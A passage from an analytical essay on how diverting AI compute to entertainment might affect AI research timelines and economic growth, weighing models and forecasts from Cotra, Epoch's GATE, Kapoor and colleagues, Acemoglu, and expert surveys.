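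The delay would be shorter in practice than it looks, for two other reasons. Entertainment might take processors that would otherwise have been used to write marketing emails, not to do research. One company's choice also matters less if its rivals keep their research compute. For example, Anthropic's research would have continued as before if OpenAI had kept Sora running.

A short delay can still be costly. A few months could decide which company leads, especially if progress is speeding up.

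### Does entertainment revenue make compute grow faster?

Entertainment uses processors, but it also brings in money to buy more. If it uses a share *d* of a company's compute, research ends up with more compute only if the extra money increases the company's total by more than *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). The total must therefore grow by more than about 11% if entertainment uses 10% of it, and must more than double if entertainment uses half.

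In the short run, entertainment is unlikely to add to research. Chips and electricity were scarce in 2026, so a company with extra revenue often had to outbid others for them or wait. Over several years, chipmakers and power companies can expand capacity if they expect enough sales. Entertainment that earns well more than its computing cost could then add to research, as gamers' spending on graphics cards eventually did.

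The amounts are small for now. Entertainment probably supplied 5% to 10% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If losing that money left the company with 10% less compute, it would fall a little over a month behind, assuming compute triples each year. A one-off increase in entertainment revenue would bring research forward by a similarly short time. Entertainment revenue would raise *g* only if it kept growing faster than the rest of the business.

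Rising sales have so far helped sustain rapid growth in compute. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled in the year to August. Revenue can't triple every year for long, though, and it reaches its limit sooner in a small market.

Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on computing and each dollar buys 35% more every year. To triple its compute every year, it would have to increase its spending about 2.2-fold a year. In less than four years, it would be spending more than the roughly $950 billion in revenue that Kommers and Holtzman count in six large entertainment and media markets. No company could win all of that revenue. If AI became mainly an entertainment business, growth in compute would probably have to slow within a few years.

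Selling AI for work would postpone the slowdown by less than the size of the market suggests. If the company could eventually spend $5 trillion a year, it could sustain the same growth for only about two years longer. Investors can also pay for compute before revenue arrives, and they will probably pay more if they expect AI to do a large part of the world's work than if they expect it to compete with television. The effect of investors' expectations on *g* is the most plausible way for entertainment to delay the research loop by years.

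If business sales stalled and lenders became nervous, revenue from entertainment subscriptions and adverts could still pay for a company to keep building data centres. Entertainment could therefore slow research when processors are scarce, but support it when money is short.

### Broad automation of ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that automated research will be the main source of AI's economic value. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that past growth depended heavily on more equipment and on improvements throughout the economy, and that companies' formal research contributed only modestly. They also think an AI that could fully replace researchers would need so many skills that it could already do most other jobs. They later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have a business interest in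 this view.

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, simulates how this kind of automation could affect economic growth. In the model, investors divide money between chips, better software and ordinary equipment. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the economy's tasks, and companies use some of their compute to run AI workers. The extra output pays for more chips. With the default settings, growth becomes much faster than any country has experienced.

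This loop includes the whole economy, so it depends more than Cotra's on what customers buy. If half of the compute for running AI goes to entertainment, there are at first half as many AI workers. At threefold annual growth, their number makes up that initial shortfall in about eight months, by the same calculation as for research. The larger risk is again to investment, since in GATE, investors buy chips because they expect AI workers to produce a lot.

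But entertainment probably wouldn't take half of the compute if AI could do most jobs. Suppose an hour of AI work replaces $30 of wages and uses $2 of computing. Companies would bid for the processors, and entertainment would get them only if viewers or advertisers paid more. Entertainment would be more likely to dominate if AI couldn't do much useful work or if firms weren't ready to use it. Erdil and Barnett's forecast would then fail because of those problems rather than because of demand for entertainment.

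AI can also transform an economy that spends much of its new wealth on leisure. If AI doubled output and people spent the gains on better films and longer holidays, GDP would still have doubled. The growth forecast would be correct, though people who hope for cures might be disappointed.

### If institutions change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will take much longer to adapt. Their paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develops an argument from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. They still call AI transformative, so they disagree with the AI 2027 team mostly about how soon the wider economy will change.

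They are also sceptical about the research loop. Kapoor and his co-authors describe a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This doesn't contradict METR's assessment, because the measured speed-up at Anthropic was mostly on well-defined tasks. AI that does only those tasks can make researchers much faster, as long as people choose the questions. But the loop couldn't run without people unless AI were also good at open-ended research.

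A shortage of compute matters less if institutions are the bottleneck. Suppose a hospital system takes ten years to reorganise, and the AI tool it needs takes two years to develop. If it can start reorganising now, a shortage that delays the tool by six months won't change when the reorganisation finishes. If it can't start until it has the tool, the reorganisation also finishes six months late, after twelve and a half years instead of twelve.

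Entertainment could affect AI's impact more by diverting people's effort than by using up processors. If AI companies earned most of their money from entertainment, they would have less reason to adapt tools to local rules, help a small firm clean up its records or send engineers into hospitals, as Detroit Edison once sent them into factories. This would slow complementary investment, though customers and specialist firms could do some of the work.

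Kapoor and his colleagues think reforms could remove some of the bottlenecks. In medicine, they ask whether computer simulations could replace part of drug testing and how regulators would have to change. Such reforms might make a new drug available several years sooner, far more than the two months it takes to make up for losing a sixth of compute when compute triples every year.

### Acemoglu's estimate of small gains

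Acemoglu's 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, is the best-known forecast of small gains. His ten-year limit of about 0.66% for total factor productivity comes from multiplying four numbers:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 19.9% |
| Share of that work that companies could profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Average saving on labour costs for those tasks | 27% |
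| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% |

The first two give 4.6% of all work, and the last two give a cost saving of about 14.4%. Multiplying these percentages gives a gain of 0.66%. If an entertainment-heavy industry made only half as many useful tools for work, the gain would fall to about 0.33%, but the conclusion that it is small would not change.

The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and companies' costs have fallen a lot since. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same approach to other published evidence. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a middle estimate of about 0.68, roughly ten times Acemoglu's.

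Recent survey data also suggest that Acemoglu's limit is too low. American workers think AI saves them 2.2% of their hours. If they turned all of that time into output, and labour is a little over half of costs, total factor productivity would already be about 1.2% higher. The true gain may be smaller, but Acemoglu's limit was for a whole decade.

Acemoglu also considers AI products that raise GDP while making people worse off. In an illustrative calculation based on the experiment on TikTok and Instagram, he found that such products could add about 2% to GDP but reduce welfare by the equivalent of about 0.7% of consumption. On these numbers, a market weighted toward entertainment could push GDP growth above his forecast while harming people.

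### What experts and forecasters expect

The latest surveys give much later dates than the AI 2027 team does, though they ask about different milestones. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. The panel answered several months before METR published its assessment, so some members may have changed their minds.

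An older and larger survey shows how much depends on the wording. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers about two milestones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, compare the median answers:

| Milestone | Median answer in 2023 | Change since the previous year's survey |
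|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labour | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

The survey told people to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption, although Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it also requires companies to adopt AI. An AI that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap between the two forecasts suggests that many answers were rough guesses. Prediction markets and models based on compute give earlier dates, with central estimates in the 2030s, according to the RAND review.

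Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When leaders said that something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. He was judging short-term predictions about what AI can do, and a good record on those doesn't show that someone can predict when AI will transform the economy, since no one has a record of predicting that yet.

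The mix of uses can explain only a small part of these disagreements. Experts on the panel and the AI 2027 team differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are forecasting different things. If compute triples every year, even diverting half of all research compute to entertainment would delay a forecast date by less than eight months. A 20-year delay would require entertainment to nearly stop compute from growing, or the forecast to depend on something other than compute, such as how quickly hospitals and governments can change.
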